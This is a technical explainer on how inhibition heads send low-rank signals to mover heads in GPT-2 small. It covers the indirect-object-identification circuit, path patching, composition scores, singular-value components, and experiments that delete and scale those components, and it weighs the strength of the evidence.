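# Low-rank communication channels from inhibition heads to mover heads in transformer language models

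## How inhibition heads steer mover heads

An inhibition head is a component of a transformer language model that reduces how much a later component, called a mover head, attends to a particular earlier word. Mover heads copy words from the prompt into the model's prediction, so when they attend less to a word, the model usually becomes less likely to predict it. The best-known examples of both are in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them while studying how the model completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, and described them in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

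Two years later, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) made the more specific claim in *Talking Heads* that the signal from an inhibition head to a mover head occupies only one or two dimensions of the model's 768-dimensional internal state at each word. They also argued that these directions are visible in the model's weights, and that setting the signal by hand makes the model better at recalling items from a list. Other groups have since studied the same heads with different methods, and they do not all measure the same thing.

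### What an attention head reads and writes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer adds stays in place unless a later component cancels it. This is why a head in layer 7 can affect a head in layer 9 without a separate connection between them.

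Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens. Heads are usually written as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

A head uses four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the stream at the current token into a list of 64 numbers, the query. The key matrix turns the stream at the current token and each earlier one into a key of the same length. The head multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. It then divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and converts them into attention weights that sum to one. The value matrix turns each token's stream into another 64 numbers. The head averages these values according to the attention weights, and the output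 matrix expands the result to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the current token.

The rest of the explanation uses only two products of these matrices. The QK matrix, query times key, determines how strongly one token attends to another. The OV matrix, output times value, determines what the head writes once it has attended to a token. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two are separable, because where a head attends and what information it moves depend on different weights.

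Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank, the number of independent directions they can produce, is at most 64 because the head passes everything through a vector of 64 numbers. A head's query therefore responds to at most 64 independent directions in the stream and is unaffected by at least 704. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also include the head's constant offsets in the QK matrix by giving every vector a 769th entry that always equals 1, and the rank is still at most 64.

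### Composition, and the query case step by step

When a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, the two heads compose, and this can happen in three ways:

- Query composition: the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and so where the later head attends.
- Key composition: the earlier head's output at some token changes that token's key, and so how much attention the token attracts.
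- Value composition: the earlier head's output at some token changes what the later head picks up when it attends there.

Inhibition heads act on mover heads through the query. Suppose a prompt mentions Mary and John, and a mover head at the last token divides its attention between the two names. If *x* is the residual stream at the last token, the mover head's attention score for John is *x* · QK · John, where "John" stands for the residual stream at the John token.

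If an earlier head adds a vector *w* at the last token, John's score becomes (*x* + *w*) · QK · John, which is the old score plus *w* · QK · John. Mary's score changes by *w* · QK · Mary. If both names started level and *w* takes 2 points off John's score (after the division by 8) while leaving Mary's alone, the attention split between Mary and John moves from 50–50 to about 88–12. The numbers are invented, and the real model also rescales the residual stream before each head reads it, but the mechanism is the same.

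The earlier head writes only at the last position, so it doesn't change the representation at the John token. Only the difference in shift between the two names matters, so a head that raised Mary's score by 2 would produce the same 88–12 split. "Inhibition" therefore describes the outcome, whether the weights lower one name's score or raise the other's.

### One prompt through the circuit

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. They call the correct answer IO (the indirect object), the two mentions of the repeated name S1 and S2, and the final token END. The name order in this example (Mary, John, John, Mary) is called ABBA, and prompts that mention John first are called BABA.

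Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The usual metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

Wang and colleagues isolated a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, which processes the example sentence roughly as follows. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend back to the first "John" and write a pointer to it. Induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) reach the same result indirectly. Heads 2.2 and 4.11, which always attend to the previous token, have already written information about the first "John" into the residual stream at the next word, "went". The induction heads match the second "John" to that information and attend to "went". This is key composition,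 which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) illustrates with the same induction mechanism.

At "to", the four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads, attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. They pick up the pointer by value composition and write their output to the residual stream at "to". The mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then include this output in their queries at the same position. They put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name and copy it.

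There is good evidence that the mover heads copy names. The researchers passed name tokens through each mover's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The circuit also has heads that work against the correct answer (10.7 and 11.10) and backup movers that take over when the main ones are missing. Knocking out all three main movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so removing a head can be a misleading test of its importance.

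Wang and colleagues kept only the 26-head circuit, which has a logit difference of about 3.1, and replaced the outputs of all four inhibition heads with their averages over prompts that have no repeated name. The logit difference fell to 0.24. Restoring one head at a time raised it to 1.01 for head 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3. These gains add up to 2.26, less than the 2.86 lost, so the heads do more together than the sum of what each does alone.

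If the mover heads avoid whichever name the earlier heads flag as a duplicate, then repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original prompts. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought up these prompts without knowing the circuit.

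### Tying the inhibition heads to the movers' queries

Changing the output of head 8.6 affects later heads, later MLPs and the final scores. To show that 8.6 matters because it alters the movers' queries, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes the head's output along only one route. The method requires a second prompt on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and there is nothing to inhibit.

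1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every head outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its stored original output except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the query that the mover heads would form in this run.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, changing only the movers' queries to the recorded ones, and measure the logit difference.

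The procedure blocks every route through another head, so any drop in the last run must have come from 8.6 through the movers' queries. It does not block routes through the MLPs, so "direct" here means "without another attention head in between". The researchers repeated this for each head over more than 200 prompt pairs. The four heads that produced a marked drop are the inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

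They had looked at the queries on a hunch, because the movers' values seemed only to copy and the key of a name early in the sentence can hardly contain much about what follows it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) later supported this hunch with a different method. It rewrites the model as a graph of linear contributions and ranks the earlier heads by the credit it assigns each for a chosen input of a later head. On 100 IOI prompts, the inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among inputs to the movers' queries and a rank of 10 among inputs to their keys.

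Automatic searches mostly recover the same four heads. However, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching, a fast scoring method, loses some of them when the circuit must be very small, because each inhibition head scores low on its own. Using the fast method only for a lenient first cut and then pruning carefully kept all four.

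Inhibition heads are also not specific to sentences about giving. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers as *Talking Heads*, reports that three inhibition heads in the larger GPT-2 medium are also active when the model answers questions about the colours of listed objects. In that task, they attend to the previous answer or to the colour options. The general names "mover head" and "inhibition head" suit this wider role better than "name mover" and "S-inhibition".

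Path patching does not identify the content of the signal. Each patch replaces a head's entire contribution to the query, which can span as many as 64 directions, so the result is the same whether one of those directions matters or all of them do.

### Splitting a matrix into read–write pairs

To go below the level of whole heads, Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard piece of linear algebra that breaks any matrix into a sum of very simple ones. A small example shows what it does:

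```
| 12  11 |     |  9.6  12.8 |     |  2.4  -1.8 |
|  4  12 |  =  |  7.2   9.6 |  +  | -3.2   2.4 |
```

Each matrix on the right has rank one. It reads its input along a single direction, multiplies by a fixed strength, called a singular value, and writes along a single direction. The first matrix reads along (0.6, 0.8), has strength 20, and writes along (0.8, 0.6). The second reads along (0.8, −0.6), has strength 5, and writes along (0.6, −0.8).

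For the input vector (1, 2), the first piece reads 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, multiplies it by 20, and writes 44 units along (0.8, 0.6), which is (35.2, 26.4). The second piece reads −0.4, multiplies it by 5, and writes −2 units along (0.6, −0.8), which is (−1.2, 1.6). The sum is (34, 28), the same as the original matrix's output. A different input would change the 44 and the −2, but the first piece could still write only along (0.8, 0.6), so a single number determines its output.

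An attention head's OV matrix splits in the same way into at most 64 components. Each component reads one direction at the token the head attends to and writes one direction at the current token. Components are numbered from zero in order of decreasing strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6. Strength depends only on the weights, and a weak component may matter more for a given behaviour than a strong one if later heads read its write direction.

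The QK matrix also splits into pieces, which Franco and Crovella call orthogonal slices. Each slice pairs one query direction with one key direction. Its contribution to an attention score is the product of the slice's strength, the amount of the query direction in the current token's stream, and the amount of the key direction in the other token's stream. The attention score is the sum of these contributions over all 64 slices.

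In these terms, the effect of *w* in the Mary and John example begins when a component of an inhibition head writes some amount along its write direction. That direction overlaps to some degree with the query directions of the mover head's slices. Each slice changes a name's attention score in proportion to the amount written, the overlap, and how much of the slice's key direction the name contains. If one component and one slice account for nearly all of the effect, the communication between the two heads reduces to a single number that someone can read off or set by hand.

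### The channel hypothesis

This search builds on an idea from Elhage and colleagues, who describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream, so pairs of heads can exchange information in a subspace (a line, a plane or some larger set of directions) that other heads don't use.

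Elhage and colleagues also expected space in the residual stream to be scarce. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that can each write along 64 directions, or 9,216 in total, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions. The MLPs add many more directions. Such crowding would favour messages that use few dimensions, but they did not show that messages in a trained model of ordinary size are this narrow. Their examples were models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and the only substantial composition in the two-layer model they analysed was key composition. Their results therefore did not cover query composition between heads one or two layers apart in GPT-2 small.

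This circuit is convenient to study because the signal from the inhibition heads to the mover heads has to pass a known point. All four inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the first mover head is in layer 9. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) singles out the residual stream at the last token just after layer 8, because the information about S1 has arrived there and no mover head has used it yet.

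An inhibition head's dimensions allow its signal to occupy anywhere from 1 to 64 directions, and the number needed depends on the signal's content. A signal to avoid "John" by name needs enough directions to distinguish John from a hundred other names, while a signal to avoid the first of two names needs only one direction, whose sign gives the position. Wang and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of signal in the inhibition heads' output, with position having a larger effect than the name. This would fit a narrow main channel with a wider one alongside it.

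The word "carry" is also ambiguous. One could count the directions that are enough to switch a mover head from one name to the other when set by hand, or the directions that must all be removed before the inhibition disappears. The second number could be much larger, because the four inhibition heads do overlapping work and there are backup heads downstream.

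## Evidence from the weights alone

A trained model's weights determine which directions each head can write along and which directions each later head responds to. If an inhibition head and a mover head share a channel, the directions the first writes along should overlap with those the second responds to, and this overlap should be detectable from the weights without running the model. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score to measure such overlap, and it picked out the induction heads in their two-layer model. On GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues learned very little from the score until they scored individual components instead of whole heads.

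### The composition score

Call the earlier head's matrix W1 and the later head's matrix W2, in the order in which a signal meets them. The score is:

```
CS(W1, W2) = ||W1 W2|| / ( ||W1|| × ||W2|| )
```

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it measures the matrix's overall strength.

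For all three types of composition, W1 is the earlier head's OV matrix. W2 is the later head's QK matrix for query composition, the transpose of that matrix for key composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition. The transpose puts the key side of the QK matrix next to the earlier head's output.

The product W1 W2 describes the two heads acting in sequence, and dividing by the two norms keeps large weights alone from producing a high score. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes. It is 1 only if each matrix has a single component and the two line up exactly, so real heads, with 64 components each, score far lower.

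Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, interpret the norm as the typical length of a matrix's output when the input is equally likely to point in any direction. The composition score therefore describes two heads on average over all input directions, but the residual streams of a real model heavily favour some directions.

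### Whole heads

Wang and colleagues had shown that the duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the inhibition head 7.9, and that 7.9 feeds the mover head 9.9. Merullo and colleagues used pairs like these to test the score, since known partners should score higher than heads with no known connection. The known partners did not reliably score higher than a randomly chosen head.

They cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the score becomes very noisy beyond toy models, but that paper studied a model much smaller than GPT-2 small. The model has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Singh and colleagues trained it from scratch to label an image of a handwritten character by matching it to one of two labelled images.

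Singh and colleagues switched heads off to find which first-layer heads in this model feed which second-layer heads. With only head 2 active in the first layer and head 3 in the second (and the second layer's value vectors held fixed), the model still reached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. Heads 1 and 5 in the first layer also fed second-layer heads. The composition scores picked out head 2 as well, but the researchers call them "way noisier" than the results from switching heads off. They used a simpler version of the score, which multiplies the earlier head's output weights directly with the later head's query, key or value weights. Their result is a reason to distrust the score in general, but they did not repeat the measurement on GPT-2 small.

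Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how well the scores pick out heads in the IOI circuit. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads with a role from the circuit, mostly following Wang and colleagues, and ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by score. They then computed the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and should be roughly 0.25 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads have a label. The composition score got 0.227 for query composition, 0.215 for value composition and 0.352 for key composition. The simpler version got 0.245 for query composition.

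For queries, the case that matters for inhibition, the whole-head score did about as well as chance. The test is rough because it gives credit for finding labeled heads, even if the two heads in a pair aren't known to communicate. But the result agrees with what Merullo and colleagues saw, and a different group ran the test with a numerical criterion.

### Why splitting the earlier head helps

Both the reason for the failure and the remedy follow from the definition. Let component *i* of the earlier head have strength *s*, unit read direction *u* and unit write direction *v*.

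1. On its own, the component has norm *s*, and its product with W2 has norm *s* × ||*v* W2||. The strength cancels, so the component's score is ||*v* W2|| / ||W2||. It depends only on the write direction and on the later head.
2. The read directions of different components are perpendicular, so their squared norms add up. The squared norm of W1 W2 is the sum of *s*² × ||*v* W2||² over all 64 components, and the squared norm of W1 is the sum of *s*².
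3. Dividing the first sum by the second, and both by ||W2||², gives the squared score of the whole head:

```
CS(whole head)² = sum of s² × CS(component)² / sum of s²
```

The squared whole-head score is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by each component's squared strength. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a fuller version of this formula that also splits the later head into components.

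An average can hide a single high value in two ways. First, the important component may be weak. Suppose a head has two components, one with strength 20 that writes along (0.8, 0.6) and one with strength 5 that writes along (0.6, −0.8), and a later head reads only along (0.6, −0.8). The first component scores 0 and the second scores 1. The average weights them by squared strength, 400 and 25, so the whole head scores √(25/425), or 0.24, even though its second component matches the later head perfectly.

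The second is that there are many components. Suppose all 64 have the same strength, one scores 0.5 and the other 63 score 0.1. The whole-head score is then the root mean square of the component scores, √((0.25 + 63 × 0.01) / 64) ≈ 0.117. If all 64 scored 0.1, it would be 0.1. Ordinary variation between heads would easily hide this difference.

A random write direction gives a baseline for these scores. In 768 dimensions, it captures on average 1/768 of the squared norm of W2, whatever W2 is, so its score is typically about 0.036.

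The component score also has an upper limit, because a single write direction can never capture a part of W2 larger than its strongest component. If the later head had 64 equally strong components, no write direction could score more than 1/8, or 0.125. A component of the earlier head can score 0.5 only if the later head has at least a quarter of its squared strength in a single component. A high score therefore requires that the later head read some direction strongly and that the earlier head write along it.

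All the numbers in these examples are arithmetic with invented scores and strengths, and none is a measurement of GPT-2 small.

### A different diagnosis

Merullo and colleagues deal with the problem by splitting the earlier head into components. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead compare whole heads, ignoring how strongly each head writes or reads along each direction. Their measure, the projection kernel, takes the 64 directions a head can write along and the 64 directions a later head's query can read, and sums the squared overlaps of all 4,096 pairs with equal weight. The result ranges from 0 to 64. If both sets of directions are drawn from the same perpendicular axes, it equals the number of axes they share. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would score about 5.3.

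On the same ranking test, the projection kernel got 0.446 for query composition, almost twice the composition score's 0.227. The pairs with the highest values include inhibition head 8.10 with the mover head 9.6 and with the backup movers 10.1 and 10.6. Apart from a constant, the projection kernel and the squared composition score differ only in the strengths, so the strengths must account for a good part of the noise.

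This also affects the component scores, because splitting the inhibition head removes only that head's singular values. The mover head's singular values are still in ||*v* W2||, where slices with larger values count for more. A component that lines up with the mover head's strongest slice will therefore stand out even if the mover head rarely uses that slice when it processes names.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that, for the head pairs with the highest composition scores, the top 10 to 100 of the 4,096 direction pairs account for most of the squared score. For the head pairs with the highest projection kernel, the contributions fall off much more gradually. Communication between heads therefore looks narrow at least partly because the composition score weights directions by their singular values. This weighting is not necessarily an error, since a head does write more along its strong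 directions, but it makes a high composition score from a few directions weaker evidence of a narrow channel than it appears.

### Which components stand out

Merullo and colleagues examined one example of each kind of composition, all from the IOI circuit.

| Earlier head | Later head | Composition | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition heads, including 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Mover head 9.9 | Query | 7.9.6, 8.6.2, 8.10.1 |
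| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | Inhibition heads, including 7.9 | Value | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | Key | None |

The clearest case is 8.6.2, whose score with the QK matrix of 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average of head 8.6's components and well above the score of head 8.6 as a whole. The comparison with the whole head is weak evidence, because the highest value in a set is never below the set's average. The gap of five standard deviations is more informative. If the scores followed a bell curve, the largest of 64 would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Under any distribution, one value among 64 can be at most about 7.9 standard deviations above the mean. These scores need not follow a bell curve, but five is still far more than chance would normally produce.

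The other inhibition heads also have a single dominant component. None of the three in the table is its head's strongest component: 8.10.1 is the second strongest, 8.6.2 the third and 7.9.6 the seventh. Keeping only the strongest component of each head, a common way to simplify a matrix, would discard all three channels. These rankings also fit the derivation, since the seventh strongest component has little weight in the whole-head average.

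The score does not depend on any text, so these outliers were not chosen to fit the IOI prompts. Even so, removing the outlier component from an inhibition head usually weakens the inhibition of the mover head on those prompts.

The duplicate-token head, 3.0, uses two components instead of one. Merullo and colleagues scored each component of 3.0 against component 7.9.6. Because both sides of the comparison have rank one, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction the 3.0 component writes and the direction 7.9.6 reads. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 score far higher than the other 62. To find out what these two components signal, the researchers ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats inserted. The two directions separated repeated tokens from the rest quite well, as one would expect if they signal that a token has occurred before.

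Previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 work together through key composition in the IOI circuit, but no component of 4.11 stands out in its composition score with 5.5. Merullo and colleagues therefore dropped key composition and focused on query and value composition.

One possible explanation is that the message identifies a word, which takes more directions than identifying a position. An induction head has to recognise which word came before, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The projection kernel, which counts all 64 directions equally, finds large overlaps between previous-token heads such as 4.11 and the induction heads. This gives some support to the explanation and suggests that the channel exists but is wide. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the three kinds of composition differ in general, and one example of each would not be enough to show it.

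### From one component to much of the circuit

If a component's score can identify the head on the other end of a known link, it might also identify links that aren't known in advance. Merullo and colleagues tested this by scoring component 7.9.6 against the earlier heads, to see which ones write along the direction it reads, and against the later heads, to see which ones read the direction it writes. In their plots, many of the heads that Wang and colleagues had placed in the IOI circuit score noticeably higher than the others. The same plots for head 7.9 as a whole look like noise.

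Merullo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that weight analysis alone can predict interactions between heads that earlier work had described, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. They took their starting point from earlier work on the circuit, which had involved thousands of runs of the model. They also knew which heads they hoped to find, and circled those heads in the plots. They say the circled heads stand out "qualitatively", but they give no threshold and don't count the circuit heads that failed to stand out or the high-scoring heads outside the circuit. They describe the result as "almost the full" circuit in the main text, but as a large chunk of it in the appendix with the plots.

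A stricter version would fix a cut-off in advance, apply it to every component in the model and compare the resulting links with the published circuit. But GPT-2 small has 9,216 attention components, so even if coincidental matches were rare, some of the links would be false. Merullo and colleagues list their dependence on existing knowledge of GPT-2 small as a limitation, and argue that it makes sense for interpretability research to build on what people already know about a particular model.

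### A new input to the mover head

To look for something new, Merullo and colleagues took the QK matrix of mover head 9.9 and found the highest-scoring component of every head in the nine layers before it. Besides the inhibition heads, four heads that no one had connected with copying had a high-scoring component (6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0). Component 8.3.0 scored higher than any other, including those of the inhibition heads.

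To see what these heads do, the researchers ran the model on documents from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and collected the places where a head put at least half of its attention on one token. Head 6.2's attention was too diffuse to interpret. Head 8.3 often attended to a word that could plausibly come next in the text, or to the last token of such a phrase.

They then ran several tests on head 8.3.

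- **Copying.** On a copying test like the one Wang and colleagues had used for the mover heads, 8.3 scored 0% and 9.9 scored 100%, so 8.3 is not a mover head. The inhibition heads also get 0%.
- **Inhibition.** Removing 8.3.0 from the model lowered the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. Setting the head's output by hand to multiples of the 8.3.0 write direction did change the mover's attention, but it did not steer it to the first or second name in the way the inhibition components do.
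- **Relevance.** They wrote 84 pairs of prompts from nine verbs and their typical objects. After "I see the pork. I am eating", head 8.3 should attend to "pork", and after "I see the pork. I am drinking" it should not. Its average attention to the noun was about 35% when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't.
- **Steering.** On web text where 8.3 is strongly active, they added the write direction of 8.3.0, multiplied by −1000, to the residual stream. The average attention of 9.9 to the word that 8.3 was attending to rose from 9% to 12%, and the effect was inconsistent from one example to the next.

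The relevance test is the most convincing of these because the gap is large and the researchers had predicted it from what they saw in the web text. However, it doesn't show why the head prefers suitable nouns. A head that attended to any word related in meaning to the current one would give the same result, since "pork" is related to "eating" whether or not it is likely to come next. The sample is also small, with only nine verbs, and "cook" and "eat" share the same five objects.

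The steering result tests the composition score's prediction that 8.3.0 can move the attention of 9.9. A rise of three percentage points is weak support, particularly after an intervention ten times larger than any the same researchers used in their list-recall experiments. The minus sign isn't meaningful by itself, because the decomposition leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary. The researchers suggest that multi-token phrases explain part of the inconsistency. For "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", while a mover head about to copy the whole phrase has to attend to "the". They say they can't draw strong conclusions about how the two heads interact.

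### From a high score to a real effect

Head 8.3 shows how far apart the score and the effect on a task can be. Its component 8.3.0 has the highest score with the mover head of any component in the model, and removing it makes almost no difference on IOI prompts. The earlier Mary and John example helps to explain why this can happen. If the vector *w* in that example is an amount *a* along a component's write direction *v*, the mover's preference for Mary over John changes by:

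```
a × ( v · QK · Mary − v · QK · John ) / 8
```

The amount *a* is the product of three numbers: the earlier head's attention to a token, how much of the component's read direction that token contains, and the component's strength. The score includes none of these, so two components that write along the same direction get the same score even if one is a hundred times stronger, or if only one of them fires on a given kind of prompt. Setting the output of 8.3 by hand did move the mover's attention between the names, so the most likely reason that removing 8.3.0 has so little effect is that the head hardly writes along this direction in IOI prompts, or writes roughly the same amount in all of them.

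The score measures only the length of the vector *v* · QK, whose 768 entries determine which tokens gain attention and which lose it. A component could therefore score high by strongly changing how much the mover attends to punctuation, without affecting its choice between Mary and John. Earlier work had shown that the inhibition heads affect attention to the names, but the weight analysis would not have shown this for a new head. Merullo and colleagues say that they can't yet identify a component's function directly from the weights.

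The score also treats the link between two heads as direct. Like the projection kernel, it ignores the MLPs, which can transform a signal between layers 7 and 9, and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that whole-head scores shift substantially under a standard preprocessing of GPT-2's weights that leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the scores depend partly on which equivalent version of the weights is used. Component scores come from the same matrices, so a comparison between papers would need to check that both used the same version. For query and key composition, the method also needs a fixed QK matrix, which models with rotary position embeddings do not have.

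## Evidence from removing and scaling single components

A high composition score means that a later head could read what a component writes, but it doesn't show that the mover head does so when it chooses between two names. To test this, Merullo and colleagues deleted single components from the weights and, in a separate experiment, replaced a head's whole output with a chosen amount of one write direction. In both experiments they tracked the attention of mover head 9.9. They studied only this mover for simplicity and report that the choice of mover matters little.

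### Deleting one component

Their measure is the inhibition score, the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a score of 1 means all the attention goes to "Mary", 0 means "Mary" and the first "John" get equal shares, and −1 means all the attention goes to the first "John". The unedited model averages about 0.7. Since the two shares can't add to more than 1, the correct name must get between 70% and 85% of the attention on average.

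The edit works as follows.

1. Decompose the OV matrix of one inhibition head into its 64 components.
2. Set the strength (singular value) of one component to zero and leave the other 63 alone.
3. Split the result back into an output matrix and a value matrix, because the model stores these two and not their product. Each gets the square root of every remaining strength.
4. Run the edited model on IOI prompts and average the inhibition score.
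5. Put the component back and repeat with the next one.

The two-by-two matrix used earlier to explain the decomposition had components of strength 20 and 5. Deleting the weaker one and splitting the rest gives:

```
|  9.6  12.8 |     | 3.58 |
|  7.2   9.6 |  =  | 2.68 |  ×  | 2.68  3.58 |
```

The column is √20 times the write direction (0.8, 0.6), and the row is √20 times the read direction (0.6, 0.8). For the input (1, 2), the output changes from (34, 28) to (35.2, 26.4), a shift of 2 units in a vector about 44 units long. But a later head that reads only along (0.6, −0.8) would lose its entire signal.

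In GPT-2 small, deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, or from the average of 0.7 to between about 0.60 and 0.65. The exception was head 7.3, where the deletion had no strong effect. Head 7.3 was also the weakest of the four inhibition heads in the circuit experiments of Wang and colleagues, but they measured its effect through all the main mover heads together. It may therefore spread its signal over several components or act mostly on mover heads other than 9.9.

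Setting a component to zero is a debatable way to remove it. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they zeroed whole heads and switched to replacing each head's output with its average, because later parts of the model may rely on a head's typical output as a constant. This is less of a problem for inhibition components, because on IOI prompts the amount each one writes is positive or negative depending on which of the two names the mover head should avoid. Zero is therefore roughly neutral, and deleting the component removes the signal without introducing a misleading one.

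### Keeping one component

A loss of 7–14% shows that the model uses the component, but not how much of the inhibition depends on components of this kind. Merullo and colleagues tested how much inhibition remained when they reduced each inhibition head to one component. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 when they kept the component with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value.

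A score of 0.04 is close to no inhibition, so the rest of the model does little to steer the mover once the inhibition heads stop working. The 0.3 is therefore almost entirely due to the components that were kept. One direction out of 64 in each head can produce a substantial part of the effect, and the composition score is a far better guide to that direction than the component's strength.

The same result shows that more than half of the inhibition score depends on the other 63 components. Merullo and colleagues describe the inhibition in each head as concentrated in "one or two components". However, the embedded text of one of their figures still contains informal working notes. According to these notes, deleting component 0 of head 8.6 also led to low inhibition, so several components in the inhibition heads matter. The notes are not a reported result, but they agree with the keep-one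 test. *Beyond Components*, which splits heads and MLPs into singular directions and uses IOI as one of its test tasks, also finds several independent computations within a single head.

### Setting the output by hand

Deleting a component shows that it matters but not what it signals. To test what it signals, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's entire output with one component's write direction, multiplied by a number between −200 and 200. The write direction has length one, so the number is the amount written. The head's attention no longer has any effect, and the head passes no information about the prompt to the mover head. The other inhibition heads run as usual.

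The experiment used 200 IOI prompts, 100 with the correct name first and 100 with the repeated name first. This split helps distinguish different kinds of signal. If a direction only made inhibition stronger, increasing it would raise the score in both halves. If it encoded a particular name, its effect would vary with the names in each prompt.

The effect of component 8.10.1 depended on the order of the names. Negative amounts raised the score when the repeated name came first and lowered it when the correct name came first, and positive amounts did the reverse. A negative amount therefore suppresses the first name and a positive amount suppresses the second, regardless of what the names are or which is correct. (Which sign goes with which position is arbitrary.) Changing this one number was enough to switch the mover's attention from one name to the other. Merullo and colleagues report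 the same kind of control for single components of other inhibition heads, though 7.3.1 again had little influence on 9.9.

The formula from the weight analysis gives the change in the mover head's preference as the amount written times the difference between the two names' responses to the write direction. If the same amount favours the same position across prompts, that difference must keep its sign when the names change. The residual stream at each name must therefore contain information about whether the name came first or second, which the mover head reads through its key. This is consistent with the earlier hunch by Wang and colleagues that the key of an early name holds little about the task, because a name's position is already determined when the model reaches it, before the prompt indicates which name will repeat.

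Results from scaling a component by large amounts need careful interpretation because the model rescales the residual stream before each head reads it. A very large vector from one head therefore shrinks everything else, including the signals from the other inhibition heads. This can't create a preference for one position by itself, but it can make one component look more dominant than it is at its natural size. The scaling experiment shows what the mover head responds to. The researchers then swapped natural signals between prompts to check the effect on the model's answer.

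### The controls

Any sufficiently large vector might disturb the mover head's attention, so Merullo and colleagues repeated the scaling with components they did not expect to have the same effect. Components 8.0.0 and 8.3.0 came from other heads in the same layer, and 8.6.10 came from an inhibition head but lay outside its presumed channel. Scaling these components did not let the researchers choose between the first and second name, as scaling 8.10.1 had.

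The most useful control is 8.3.0, the top scorer in the weight analysis, because it shows that a direction can be strongly connected to the mover's query without carrying this signal. The control from head 8.6 shows that a direction can also belong to an inhibition head without carrying the signal.

Three directions are still a small sample of the 9,216 in the model's attention heads. Testing them rules out the explanation that a large push in any direction would work, but it doesn't show how many other directions would. Scaling a random sample of several hundred components in the same way would give a better idea of how unusual 8.10.1 is.

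### Position and name in the same output

The scaling result fits an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the output of the inhibition heads: the position of the repeated name and its identity. They ran the model on altered versions of each prompt, recorded what all four heads wrote, and inserted that output into the run on the original prompt. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the alterations work like this:

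- Swapping the opening names ("When John and Mary … John gave") inverts the position signal, because John now comes first, and leaves the name signal alone.
- Replacing both names with unrelated ones in the same places ("When Anna and Peter … Peter gave") keeps the position signal and makes the name signal irrelevant.
- Repeating the other name ("When Mary and John … Mary gave") inverts both signals.

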